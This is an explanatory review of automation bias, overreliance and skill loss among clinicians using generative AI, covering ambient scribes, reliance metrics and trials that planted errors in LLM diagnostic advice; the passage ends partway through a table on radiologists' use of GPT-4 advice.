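# Automation bias, overreliance and skill loss among clinicians who use generative AI

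## AI drafts and suggestions in clinical work, and the terms for relying on them

Large language models (LLMs) learn from vast amounts of text and produce fluent text in response to a prompt. Since about 2023, hospitals and medical practices have used them for the writing that takes up much of a clinician's day, such as visit notes, discharge summaries and replies to patients' messages. Usually the model writes an AI draft, and a clinician checks it, edits it and signs or sends it. Clinicians also ask LLMs about diagnoses and treatments. Both uses are safe only to the extent that clinicians notice errors in the text. Researchers and doctors worry that clinicians will accept errors they would have caught in their own work, that their skills will weaken once a tool does part of the job, and that trainees who start out with the tool will never acquire those skills.

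### One visit note, from microphone to record

An ambient scribe records a consultation and drafts the visit note from it. Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, describe how one works in their cardiology clinic at the OLVG hospital in Amsterdam. The scribe comes with Epic, a widely used electronic health record (EHR) system, which clinicians use to read, write and sign patients' records.

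The cardiologist opens the patient's chart on the desktop and asks whether the patient minds being recorded. The cardiologist then starts the recording on a smartphone, which serves only as a microphone. When the consultation ends, the phone uploads the audio, and 15 to 60 seconds later a draft note appears in the chart, sometimes with suggested orders. The system deletes the audio after a week, so nobody can replay it later to check what the patient said.

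*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) divides what happens in those 15 to 60 seconds into stages. The device turns sound into numbers. Speech recognition turns the numbers into a transcript and assigns each statement to a likely speaker. An LLM then turns the transcript into a note, adding likely text piece by piece under instructions about the format. Each stage has only the previous stage's output to work from, so early mistakes tend to carry through to later stages. If the doctor sees a swollen ankle but does not mention it aloud, the system does not capture it. The draft can also present a doctor's question as the patient's statement, a father's heart attack as the patient's own, or a symptom the patient denied as one the patient has. Relevant information that the draft leaves out is missing content; a statement with no basis in the source is fabricated content,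 which many writers call a hallucination. Kuhn cites a simulated test of five scribes in which omissions made up roughly three-quarters of all errors, and notes that they may be harder to detect than wrong insertions because nothing on the page draws attention to them.

Some scribes also read the chart. In Amsterdam, when the patient and doctor talk about a "diuretic", Epic's scribe can match the word to the documented prescription, furosemide 20 mg once daily. Meijer and de Jong do not name the model it uses. Singapore General Hospital built its own scribe, Note Buddy. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, which reports a study that ran from December 2024 to May 2025, identifies Note Buddy's model as OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI has released several stronger models since. An error rate applies to a particular model at a particular date, so a figure from 2024 may be too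 low or too high for the tool a clinic uses today.

The doctor then has to review the draft. The Amsterdam cardiologists found the stomach drug pantoprazole rendered as *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol as a remark that the patient was having no fun. Anyone who reads those lines will catch the errors. Another cardiology note included "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had talked about past cancer treatment. This error was more worrying because the line is fluent and looks like something a doctor would write. Meijer and de Jong say that specialists tend to sign junior doctors' notes after a quick scan, and that they found this habit unsafe with AI drafts, where every line needs reading. Documentation time per visit fell by about 30% in their clinic's first evaluation, but the doctors now have to wait for the draft and check it between patients.

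A physician's signature ends the review of a note, even if the physician barely reviewed it. Medical Economics' *Take note* (2026) reports that 70% of physicians in the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) health system use a scribe, and that the system has no technical way to ensure they read a note before signing it. They are still responsible for the notes they sign.

Once a clinician signs the note, everyone else takes it as fact. The next doctor bases treatment on it, the billing department codes from it, and the patient may read it at home. KFF Health News describes a Pennsylvania woman whose doctor showed her the AI summary at the end of the visit and who could look it up again on the patient portal. An AI scribe that reads the chart may also use the note for its next draft, so an error the clinician missed can reappear as if it were established history.

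### Other kinds of output, and how many clinicians use them

An LLM can draft a discharge summary, which tells the patient's next doctors what happened during a hospital stay. It can also draft a reply to a patient's message for a doctor or nurse to edit and send, or a radiology report for a radiologist to check against the images. Given a description of a case, it can suggest diagnoses, often as a ranked list. Services such as OpenEvidence answer clinical questions with references to the medical literature.

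The share of clinicians who use such tools depends on what counts as use. In the American Medical Association's (AMA's) *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February 2026, 72% of the US physicians surveyed said they had at least one AI tool in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The AMA's headline figure of 81% adds the 9% who were unsure what their practice offered. The question listed 17 uses, some of which need no LLM, so 72% is best read as an upper limit on LLM use. The shares for single uses were much lower, at 28% for visit notes, charts or billing codes, 19% for drafting replies to patients and 17% for help with diagnosis.

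Later figures are higher. Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, reports a November survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors, in which more than half of US physicians said they used AI daily. These figures are all self-reported. Usage logs give a firmer count for one product, OpenEvidence, which had 355 monthly active users in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that clinicians with fewer than ten years in practice asked the most questions and that three of the study's co-authors work for OpenEvidence.

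### Automation bias, complacency and trust

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid in place of one's own search and judgement or, in the standard definition, to use it as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It causes two kinds of error, and Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) produced both in one experiment, reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They asked 120 Australian medical students in their final two years to prescribe for simulated patients. Each scenario included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. The prescribing software gave correct alerts in some scenarios, wrong alerts in others and none in the rest, and every student worked through all three kinds.

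An error of omission is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. Students prescribed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of scenarios when there were no alerts, and in 77.8% when the software had alerts but did not show one for that drug. The bias is the difference of 28.7 percentage points, since the students missed about half of the dangerous drugs even without alerts.

An error of commission is acting on wrong advice. In a study of simulated alerts by Lyell and colleagues, students withheld a safe drug in 64.3% of scenarios when a false alert warned against it, compared with 7.4% without alerts. They did so even though the experimenters had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and a drug reference was available on the same screen. Correct alerts cut missed errors to 8.3%. The study tested students, years before LLMs reached the clinic, so its percentages cannot be assumed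 to apply to doctors reading AI drafts.

"Omission" can refer to content missing from a draft or to a doctor's failure to notice a problem. If a draft leaves out a penicillin allergy, it has missing content, and if the doctor then signs it without noticing, the doctor has made an error of omission. Missing content doesn't always lead to this error, because in many cases the doctor notices it.

Automation bias concerns how someone weighs an aid's output when making a decision, while complacency, a related idea that overlaps with it in practice, concerns how closely they monitor the aid. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) describes people using an imperfect system as least likely to catch its errors when it has been generally reliable, they have several tasks at once, and their shift is nearly over. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at UCSF, made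 a similar point about AI scribes to Medical Economics. He thought that after 49 perfect notes, he would not be fully attentive to the fiftieth.

Trust in an AI tool is reasonable when it matches how well the tool performs on the task at hand. A doctor who has checked an AI scribe's drafts of routine follow-up visits for months, and found few errors, has good grounds to expect few in the next one. She has weaker grounds if the next patient speaks through an interpreter in a noisy room. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior. A person can have one without the other. In an Elsevier survey of 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries, 49% said they used AI for work, but only 37% called AI tools trustworthy (Business Standard, *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance*). Overreliance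 means accepting a tool's output more often than its accuracy on the task warrants.

### Two rates, and why average accuracy can mislead

Appropriate reliance means taking advice when it is right and resisting it when it is wrong. Researchers measure it by having people answer first, then showing them the AI's answer and asking for a final decision. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out formulas for two rates, which in plain words are these:

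- Reliance on correct advice: among the cases where the clinician was wrong and the AI right, the share in which the clinician switched to the AI's answer.
- Resistance to incorrect advice: among the cases where the clinician was right and the AI wrong, the share in which the clinician held firm.

An invented example shows why one needs both. A doctor diagnoses 100 patients, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion.

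| Doctor's first answer | AI's answer | Patients | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 55 | 55 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 |
| All patients | | 100 | 82 |

The doctor was right about 65 patients alone and 82 with the AI. Her reliance on correct advice was 80%, because she switched to the AI's answer in 24 of the 30 cases where she was wrong and it was right. Her resistance to incorrect advice was only 30%, because she gave up a correct diagnosis in 7 of the 10 cases where the AI was wrong. Those seven errors don't show in her overall score because the AI was right so often. If she had copied every suggestion, she would have been right about 85 patients, with a resistance of zero.

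Now suppose she moves to a clinic whose patients the AI handles badly. She still diagnoses 65 in 100 patients correctly on her own. Of those 100, she and the AI are both right for 35, only the AI is right for 10, only she is right for 30, and both are wrong for 25. If she keeps the same habits, she ends with 35 + 8 + 9 = 52 correct diagnoses, 13 fewer than she would make without the tool.

The rates also have problems. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a formal statistical basis and can lead to contradictions. It proposes separating how often people follow the AI from how well they can tell one case from another. The criticism has some merit, because the rates classify decisions in hindsight. A doctor cannot know in advance which suggestion is wrong, and following a very accurate tool on an ambiguous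 case may be sensible even when it turns out badly.

These measures also need a first answer from the doctor for comparison, and a doctor who opens an AI draft has usually not written one. For drafts, the closest equivalent to resistance is the share of planted errors (mistakes researchers insert on purpose) that the clinician finds and corrects. Most of the work on measurement comes from outside medicine, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

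### Losing a skill, never gaining it, and learning it wrong

The resistance rate covers only patients for whom the doctor knew the right answer to begin with. If her knowledge fades, patients move from the third row of the table to the fourth, where she and the AI are both wrong. Her resistance rate could stay at 30% because it leaves those patients out, so skill needs to be measured separately.

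Deskilling is the loss of a skill a clinician once had. In the most discussed example, endoscopists working without AI detected precancerous growths less often after their centres had introduced it than before. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work during training. Mis-skilling is learning wrong facts or habits from a tool's errors or biases. Medical educators popularised the three terms through a framework for supervising trainees who use AI.

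### What each kind of evidence can answer

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that evidence of automation bias in tasks done with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. The evidence on clinicians comes in several forms, which can be used to answer different questions.

Psychological theory can explain why, and predict when, someone might check a smooth paragraph less carefully than a flashing alert, but it does not provide error rates. Researchers can measure these by planting errors in an experiment and counting how many get through. If they also randomly assign people to good or bad advice, they can show that the advice caused the wrong decisions. Such experiments cannot show how often this happens on a ward, where researchers do not set the error rate and clinicians are not taking part in a study.

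Studying how clinicians rely on AI drafts requires observing the tools in use, through edit logs, reading times and audits of signed notes. Edit logs alone can't show whether a clinician left a draft unchanged because it needed no corrections or because they didn't read it. Legal and professional rules separately determine who is responsible for the text after it is signed. Researchers also test whether clinicians catch more errors when the interface makes checking easier or forces them to think first.

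Before-and-after studies of skill compare clinicians' unaided work before and after a tool was introduced, though other things in the clinic may also have changed. Studies of learners test whether people who practised with AI do worse once they no longer have it. Surveys record what clinicians believe about their reliance and skills, and how worried they are. Surveys are a poor guide to how many errors clinicians miss, since people cannot report what they failed to notice.

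## Why people check fluent text differently from alerts and risk scores

Psychologists developed the theory of automation bias by studying aids that didn't write prose, such as cockpit warnings, computer readings of heart tracings and marks on X-ray images. Many of these experiments date from before 2010. They explain a good deal about why a clinician might accept a wrong answer from a machine, but applying them to fluent text requires further assumptions, and researchers have tested only some of these.

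### Attention, and the cost of wrong advice

Researchers used to study complacency and automation bias separately. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on each and explained both effects by attention. Complacency occurs when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. For example, someone who has to steer an aircraft and also watch an engine monitor will tend to focus on steering and neglect the monitor. In automation bias, the person attends to the aid's answer and too little to the evidence behind it. Neither effect is simply laziness. Goddard points out in her thesis on automation bias in prescribing that people under strain rely on an aid to spare their attention, and that their work improves as long as the aid is right.

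If scarce attention causes automation bias, a heavier load should produce more errors, but the results are mixed. In their prescribing experiment, Lyell and colleagues gave students scenarios with either six or seventeen pieces of clinical information, and interrupted some of the shorter ones with a dose calculation. Neither the extra information nor the interruptions made automation bias worse. One study in Goddard's thesis found that people did better on harder trials, apparently because the difficulty made them look more closely. Lyell and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people followed wrong advice after looking at all the information they needed to reject it, so a doctor can read every line of a draft without checking whether it is right.

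The best-known estimate of the damage comes from *Automation bias*, a systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) that Goddard's thesis sets out in full. Their search ended in January 2010 and produced 13,821 papers, of which 74 met the criteria. Four healthcare studies were similar enough to pool. Each compared people who were shown wrong or flawed computer output with people who worked without it. People shown the output got 231 of 427 decisions wrong (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for those without it. The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44), which means that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by about a quarter relative to working without it.

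Some people who agreed with wrong advice would have made the same mistake on their own. A stricter measure counts only negative consultations, in which someone has the right answer, sees wrong advice and switches. Goddard found four studies that reported them, at rates from 6% to 11% of cases. In two of these studies, the aids helped on balance but also introduced new errors. In one, doctors gained a correct diagnosis in 12% of cases and lost one in 6%. In the other, the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, although clinicians gave up a correct answer in 7% of cases.

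These figures are hard to apply to other tools. Goddard notes that the studies rarely stated how often the aid was right, which probably affects how willing people are to follow it.

### From one claim to forty

An interruptive alert presents a single claim. In the system that Lyell and colleagues built, an alert appeared as soon as a student entered a prescription. It showed the type of problem and its details, and before continuing, the student had to remove the drug or override the alert and type a reason. The student knew exactly which claim to check and could check it in the drug reference.

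Doctors in practice override most alerts because so many do not matter for their patient, so the usual worry is that doctors trust alerts too little. The experiment did not reproduce that problem. Students overrode correct alerts in only 8.3% of scenarios, but every correct alert concerned a drug that was dangerous for the patient, and the students had heard beforehand that the alerts were highly accurate. Their trust caused problems when the software gave no alert. Some researchers say that people *comply* with an aid when it signals a problem and *rely* on it when it signals that all is well.

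A risk score, a computer reading of an electrocardiogram (ECG) or a mark on a mammogram does not usually interrupt work, but like an alert, it contains one claim that a clinician can check against one source. The heart tracing is on the same sheet as the computer's reading, and a mark on a mammogram shows the radiologist where to look. In four studies in Goddard's thesis, inaccurate marks made readers miss more disease and raise more false alarms, but other studies of such marks found no automation bias. One of these suggested that readers could easily dismiss the computer's false alarms because they looked different from the mistakes people make.

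Even when output is easy to check, clinicians may not check it. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease consultations, cites a study of ECGs that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases the patient received unnecessary drugs to treat the rhythm or thin the blood.

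An AI-drafted visit note may contain forty claims. If each has a 99.5% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all forty are right is 0.995^40, or about 82%, so about 18% of notes would contain at least one error. The doctor approves the whole note with one signature, but would have had to decide on each of forty alerts separately.

The claims in a drafted note also come from different sources. One sentence may come from what the patient said and another from a prescription in the chart, while the model may have made up a third because such notes often include it. To check them all, the doctor must remember the conversation and open several parts of the record. An ordinary draft doesn't show which sentences are doubtful. In one experiment with an older type of aid, people relied on advice more appropriately when the display updated the aid's confidence for each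 piece of advice instead of giving one fixed figure for the whole system.

To notice that something is missing from an AI-generated note, the doctor has to think of what should be there, which takes much the same work as writing the note. An alert system has a similar weakness when it fails to warn about a dangerous drug, but the doctor can at least see the prescription on the screen.

Finally, an AI draft sounds like a clinician, which can make its errors harder to notice. Nonsense such as the Dutch scribe's *plantenzorg* ("plant care") is as easy to dismiss as a computer's odd mark on a mammogram. As models improve, such errors will probably become rarer, and a larger share of those that remain may be plausible, like "continue chemotherapy".

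### Which parts of the argument have evidence behind them

Experiments with older aids support the claim that wrong advice draws people away from correct answers. They also show that people miss problems when an aid that normally warns them fails to do so. In one study, doctors were more likely to follow wrong advice when the screen displayed it prominently. Another suggested that people under time pressure are more likely to overuse displays that tell them what to do than displays that only describe the situation, because an instruction removes a step from the decision. A finished draft removes several steps, but none of these studies tested drafts.

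In the closest older study of document checking, one of the four in Goddard's pooled estimate, nurses looked for medication errors in handwritten and computer-generated orders for continuous drug infusions for children. They preferred the computer-generated orders and missed more errors in them, 38 of 72 against 29 of 72. The nurses may have checked the tidier pages less carefully. But the difference could be due to chance, since there were few observations and the confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.92 to 1.87.

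The idea that fluent text makes clinicians less careful is still a conjecture. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than the output deserves, but found no studies that had tested this directly. *Black Box Warning* argues that clinicians will easily overlook an LLM's fabrications, but its evidence comes from mammograms, ECGs and prescribing alerts. Trials that plant errors in ChatGPT's advice can show whether doctors follow wrong advice, but not whether fluency is the reason. To test that, researchers would have to present the same wrong claim as an alert, a score and a paragraph.

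In some ways, fluent text may be easier to check than an alert or a score. It can include reasons, and Goddard suggests that a user who finds a fault in an explanation is more likely to realise that the advice is wrong. A score of 0.83 comes with no reasoning to check. The doctor who signs a visit note was also in the room, whereas a radiologist may know the patient only from an image and a referral. These advantages might outweigh the effect of fluency for some errors, such as recording a symptom the patient plainly denied, but might not help with others, such as a wrong dose when the doctor never knew the right one.

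### Experiments with image aids

In a 2023 JAMA study, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes one model that was biased towards diagnosing heart failure in overweight people. Its explanation highlighted the body fat tissue it had used in the image, so anyone who asked why fat should be a sign of heart failure could have seen the fault. The explanations still did not reliably protect clinicians, and Michael Sjoding, a co-author at the University of Michigan, said the result should be "a big 'proceed with caution' sign". The result suggests that people may not notice bad reasoning even when they can see it, and a highlighted patch on a single image is far less to check than a page of text.

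Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured how well experience protects against automation bias. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, the standard grading of how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written the ratings themselves. The first ten ratings were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

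| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestion was correct, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would have had little reason to suspect that its junior readers were much more vulnerable to wrong suggestions. The experiment compared wrong suggestions with correct ones rather than with no suggestion, so the drop in accuracy combines the help people got from good advice with the harm they suffered from bad advice. It also shows how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI, but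 not what kinds of errors a working product would make or how often.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a working model that made real errors. They asked 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this estimate to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour for genetic testing. The experts first worked alone. Two weeks later they saw the same images with estimates from an image-recognition model, which also marked the cells it had detected. The model was accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

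The researchers called an estimate correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one form of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, an expert moved their estimate across that threshold to agree with the model. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of these and overturned a correct judgement in the other 38, which is about 7% of all assisted assessments and within the 6% to 11% range from the older studies.

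Following the model did slightly more harm than good when experts judged whether a sample had enough tumour. But without a time limit, the model reduced their average distance from the true percentage from 13.6 points to 11.7. Both results can hold because many estimates moved a little closer to the truth while a few crossed the threshold that matters for treatment.

The 7% is a share of all assisted assessments, including those where the model was right, so it does not show how often the experts resisted incorrect advice. Some of the 38 changes may also have had nothing to do with the model, because people's estimates vary from day to day. An expert who guessed 27% one week might guess 23% two weeks later. To measure that variation, the researchers would have needed a group that repeated the task without AI.

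Half of the assessments took place under a ten-second countdown. The time limit did not change the number of overturned judgements, which was 19 of 280 in both conditions. The errors in those cases were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points from the truth compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues did not test this difference statistically, and it could easily be chance, because there were so few cases in each condition and the errors varied widely. They have firmer evidence that time pressure increased reliance on the model. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the model and 1 means adopting its estimate, the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant change.

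Overall, the experts gave the model's estimate almost as much weight as their own earlier one, though more experienced experts moved towards it less. Experts also felt more confident with the model's help, and those who felt more confident in their assisted answers tended to have moved further towards the model's estimate. A clinician's confidence in an AI-assisted decision is therefore poor evidence that she checked it.

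### Looking for errors that hardly ever come

Most safety plans for medical AI rely on clinicians to catch its mistakes. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before use, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). Clinicians who are already short of time and attention must then supervise a machine as well. In the JAMA commentary *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue that human watchfulness is an unreliable safeguard and suggest designs to support it. Wachter, a physician, doubted that he would read the fiftieth note as carefully as the first 49.

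AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, uses the term "vigilance decrement" for this loss of attention when errors are rare. Experiments with older automation support this. Several studies in Goddard's thesis found that people made more errors of complacency when an aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and sometimes did better with a less reliable aid because they kept watching it. In one study, familiarity with a particular aid made people worse at monitoring it. Training reduced complacency more clearly than it reduced automation bias. Most of these studies tested people who were monitoring a system while doing something else, as pilots do, which is a different task from editing a note.

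The rarity of errors cannot be the whole explanation for overreliance. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, and radiologists still got most of the images with wrong suggestions wrong themselves. People can over-rely on an aid that is often wrong if they have reason to think it is good and do not find out when it fails.

A clinician who checks less also learns less about how often the tool is wrong. Suppose a doctor signs 20 AI drafts a day. If 10% contain an error and she catches 60% of those, she notices about six errors in a five-day week. If 3% contain an error and she catches 20%, she receives three flawed drafts a week but notices only about one every eight working days. The tool then seems to her to be wrong in 0.6% of drafts, a fifth of the real rate. That encourages her to check even less, so she catches fewer errors and the tool seems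 more accurate. To learn the real rate, she needs someone else to compare a sample of signed notes with what was actually said.

### How many errors are left after signing

For patients, the important figure is the share of signed notes that are wrong. If each flawed draft has one error, it is a simple product:

*errors left in signed text = share of drafts with an error × share of those errors that clinicians miss*

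The two tools from the previous example can serve again, with two further cases. All the numbers are invented.

| Drafts with an error | Errors caught | Errors missed | Signed notes with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 40% | 4% |
| 5% | 20% | 80% | 4% |
| 3% | 20% | 80% | 2.4% |
| 3% | 0% | 100% | 3% |

Clinicians catch a much smaller share of the errors when the tool errs in 3% of drafts, but the signed notes are still more accurate, with 24 flawed notes in every 1,000 instead of 40. A falling catch rate therefore does not by itself show that a better tool has made care more dangerous. The gain disappears if the share of errors missed rises as fast as the error rate falls. For example, if the error rate halves from 10% to 5% and the share missed doubles from 40% to 80%, there are still 40 flawed notes in every 1,000.

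That offset has a limit, because at worst clinicians miss every error. Once fewer than 4% of drafts contain an error, the signed notes must be better than under the old tool, even if nobody reads the drafts. This is a strong argument for improving the drafts. But a hospital that moves to a better tool cannot assume its clinicians are still catching many errors, since most of the improvement could come from the model while review has nearly stopped.

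The calculation treats all errors as equal, but some errors do more harm than others. Suppose 5 of the 40 errors left by the weaker tool would change a patient's treatment, compared with 8 of the 24 left by the better one. The better tool would produce fewer wrong notes but more harm. This could happen if the improved model stopped producing nonsense words that everyone caught anyway but kept making plausible mistakes about drugs.

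The share of errors that doctors miss also depends on the kind of error. If three-quarters of the errors are omissions, as in the simulated test that Kuhn cites, a doctor who misses 30% of wrong statements and 70% of omissions misses 60% of errors overall. An experiment that planted only wrong statements would give a miss rate of 30%, and using that figure in the formula would underestimate the errors left in the record by half.

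## Experiments that planted errors in diagnostic advice

Qazi and colleagues (2025) planted errors in an LLM's diagnostic advice in a randomised trial. They reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which NEJM AI later published.

### Forty-four physicians and six cases

The trial ran in Pakistan from 20 June to 15 August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their answers. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from short written case descriptions (vignettes). They could use their normal reference sources and, if they wished, open a recommendation from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for each case. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

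The errors in the trial had to be subtle, clinically significant and recognisable to a trained doctor, according to the registry record reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*. As an invented example, suppose a man has tearing pain between the shoulder blades and a different blood pressure in each arm. These are signs of a tear in the aorta, but in the altered advice a heart attack is listed first. The error is recognisable because a doctor who knows the signs can see it, subtle because a heart attack is a natural thing to suspect in a man with chest pain, and clinically significant because treating him for a heart attack could kill him.

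Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing which group had written them.

| Measure | No planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These intervals come from the preprint and differ from those in NEJM AI.

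The two measures overlap. The registered scoring scheme gave 18 points for the best leading diagnosis and 9 for a reasonable alternative, but only one point for each plausible diagnosis on the physician's list and one for each correct finding. A physician who reasoned well but chose the wrong diagnosis therefore lost a large part of the reasoning score, and the 14-point difference mostly reflects whether physicians picked the right diagnosis. The original plan, in the trial's April 2025 entry in a register of economics experiments (AEA RCT Registry, *Trust or Verify*, 2025), gave the leading diagnosis only two points. The heavier weighting was already in the record while the trial was recruiting, so the researchers did not choose it after seeing the final results.

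### The effect on a single flawed case

The scores in the table average six cases, and the advice was sound in three of them. If the planted errors had no effect on those three, the physicians who received errors would have scored 84.9% on them, like the control group, and 61.7% on the flawed cases, for an overall average of 73.3%. The same calculation for the top-choice diagnosis also gives 61.7%. On the adjusted figures, the harm in a flawed case would be double the six-case average, at 28 points for reasoning and about 37 for the top choice.

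Scores varied more in the group with errors, with a standard deviation of 30.5 points against 19.7 in the other group, as one would expect if some cases went badly wrong and the rest went normally. But doubling may overstate the effect, because a physician who spots an error in one case may distrust good advice in the next and lose points there too. Scores for the three flawed vignettes alone would show how much of the difference came from them.

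The errors could mislead only physicians who opened the advice, and about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If all of the harm fell on them, the errors lowered their scores by about 40 points per flawed case (28 divided by 0.7). This figure is rough because some of them may have opened the advice for only a few cases.

The average loss depends on how often the advice is wrong, and in everyday use a doctor would not put up with advice that was wrong anywhere near half the time. If one recommendation in twenty contained an error, and each error still lowered performance by 28 points, the average loss would be 1.4 points. Each error might lower performance by more than that, though, because people tend to watch a tool less closely when it rarely fails.

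GPT-4o's age matters less here than in most studies because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. The same group used ChatGPT-5.1 in a later trial of warning cues, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

### Whether wrong advice is worse than none

Physicians in the trial did worse with flawed AI advice than with sound advice, despite 20 hours of training. Because every physician had access to AI, the trial cannot show whether flawed advice left them worse off than no advice would have.

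Physicians who received planted errors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues may even have done better than they would have without AI. They scored 73.3%. An earlier Pakistani trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, did include a group without AI. Physicians in that trial scored 42.6% with conventional resources and 71.4% with an LLM. The cases and scoring may have differed between the trials, so the gap between 42.6% and 73.3% is not a reliable measure of the effect, but it is large enough that we can't safely conclude the flawed advice was worse than no AI.

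*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a Spanish experiment in which 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients in April and May 2025. A diagnostic assistant built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini listened to each consultation and updated its suggestions as the conversation went on. The doctor could see these suggestions in 140 consultations. In the other 120, the assistant still produced them, but the doctor couldn't see them.

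The researchers chose difficult cases instead of planting errors, and the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations (38%). When doctors could see a wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%), compared with 19 of 47 (40.4%) when the suggestion was hidden. The matches with hidden suggestions indicate that many of the doctors in those 29 consultations would probably have made the same mistake on their own.

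After adjustment, seeing the wrong suggestion raised the share of matches by 17.0 percentage points. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 36.8 points, so the true effect could be large or zero. Overall, doctors still did better with the assistant. After adjustment, their top three diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. For the first diagnosis alone, the gain was smaller and could have been due to chance. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. The comparison also favoured the assistant because doctors without it could not look anything up. The simulated patients ran on GPT-4o and may have described their symptoms in terms that were easy for the assistant to recognise.

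A pathology trial shows even more clearly how misleading it can be to count how often clinicians' diagnoses match wrong advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports on an image model, not an LLM. The model displayed a wrong diagnosis in 120 assessments, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it in 93 of them (77.5%). But in 81 of those 93, the pathologist had already been wrong without the model, and only 12 diagnoses changed from right to wrong.

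Some evidence does show that wrong advice is worse than no advice, as the pooled studies of older aids did. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy significantly below its unaided level. The harm from wrong advice depends on how many clinicians would have got the case right alone.

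### Radiologists who overruled GPT-4

Doctors reject some of the wrong advice they get from LLMs, and sometimes most of it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short history and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked without an LLM. The others received GPT-4's advice, including its errors, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, step-by-step reasoning that led to a diagnosis, or a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each.

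| Format of GPT-4's advice | GPT-4's first diagnosis correct | Radiologists who gave the same answer when it was wrong | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 25% to 31% | +5.0 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | +12.2 points |
| List of five | 65% | 63% to 80% | +2.5 points (not significant) |

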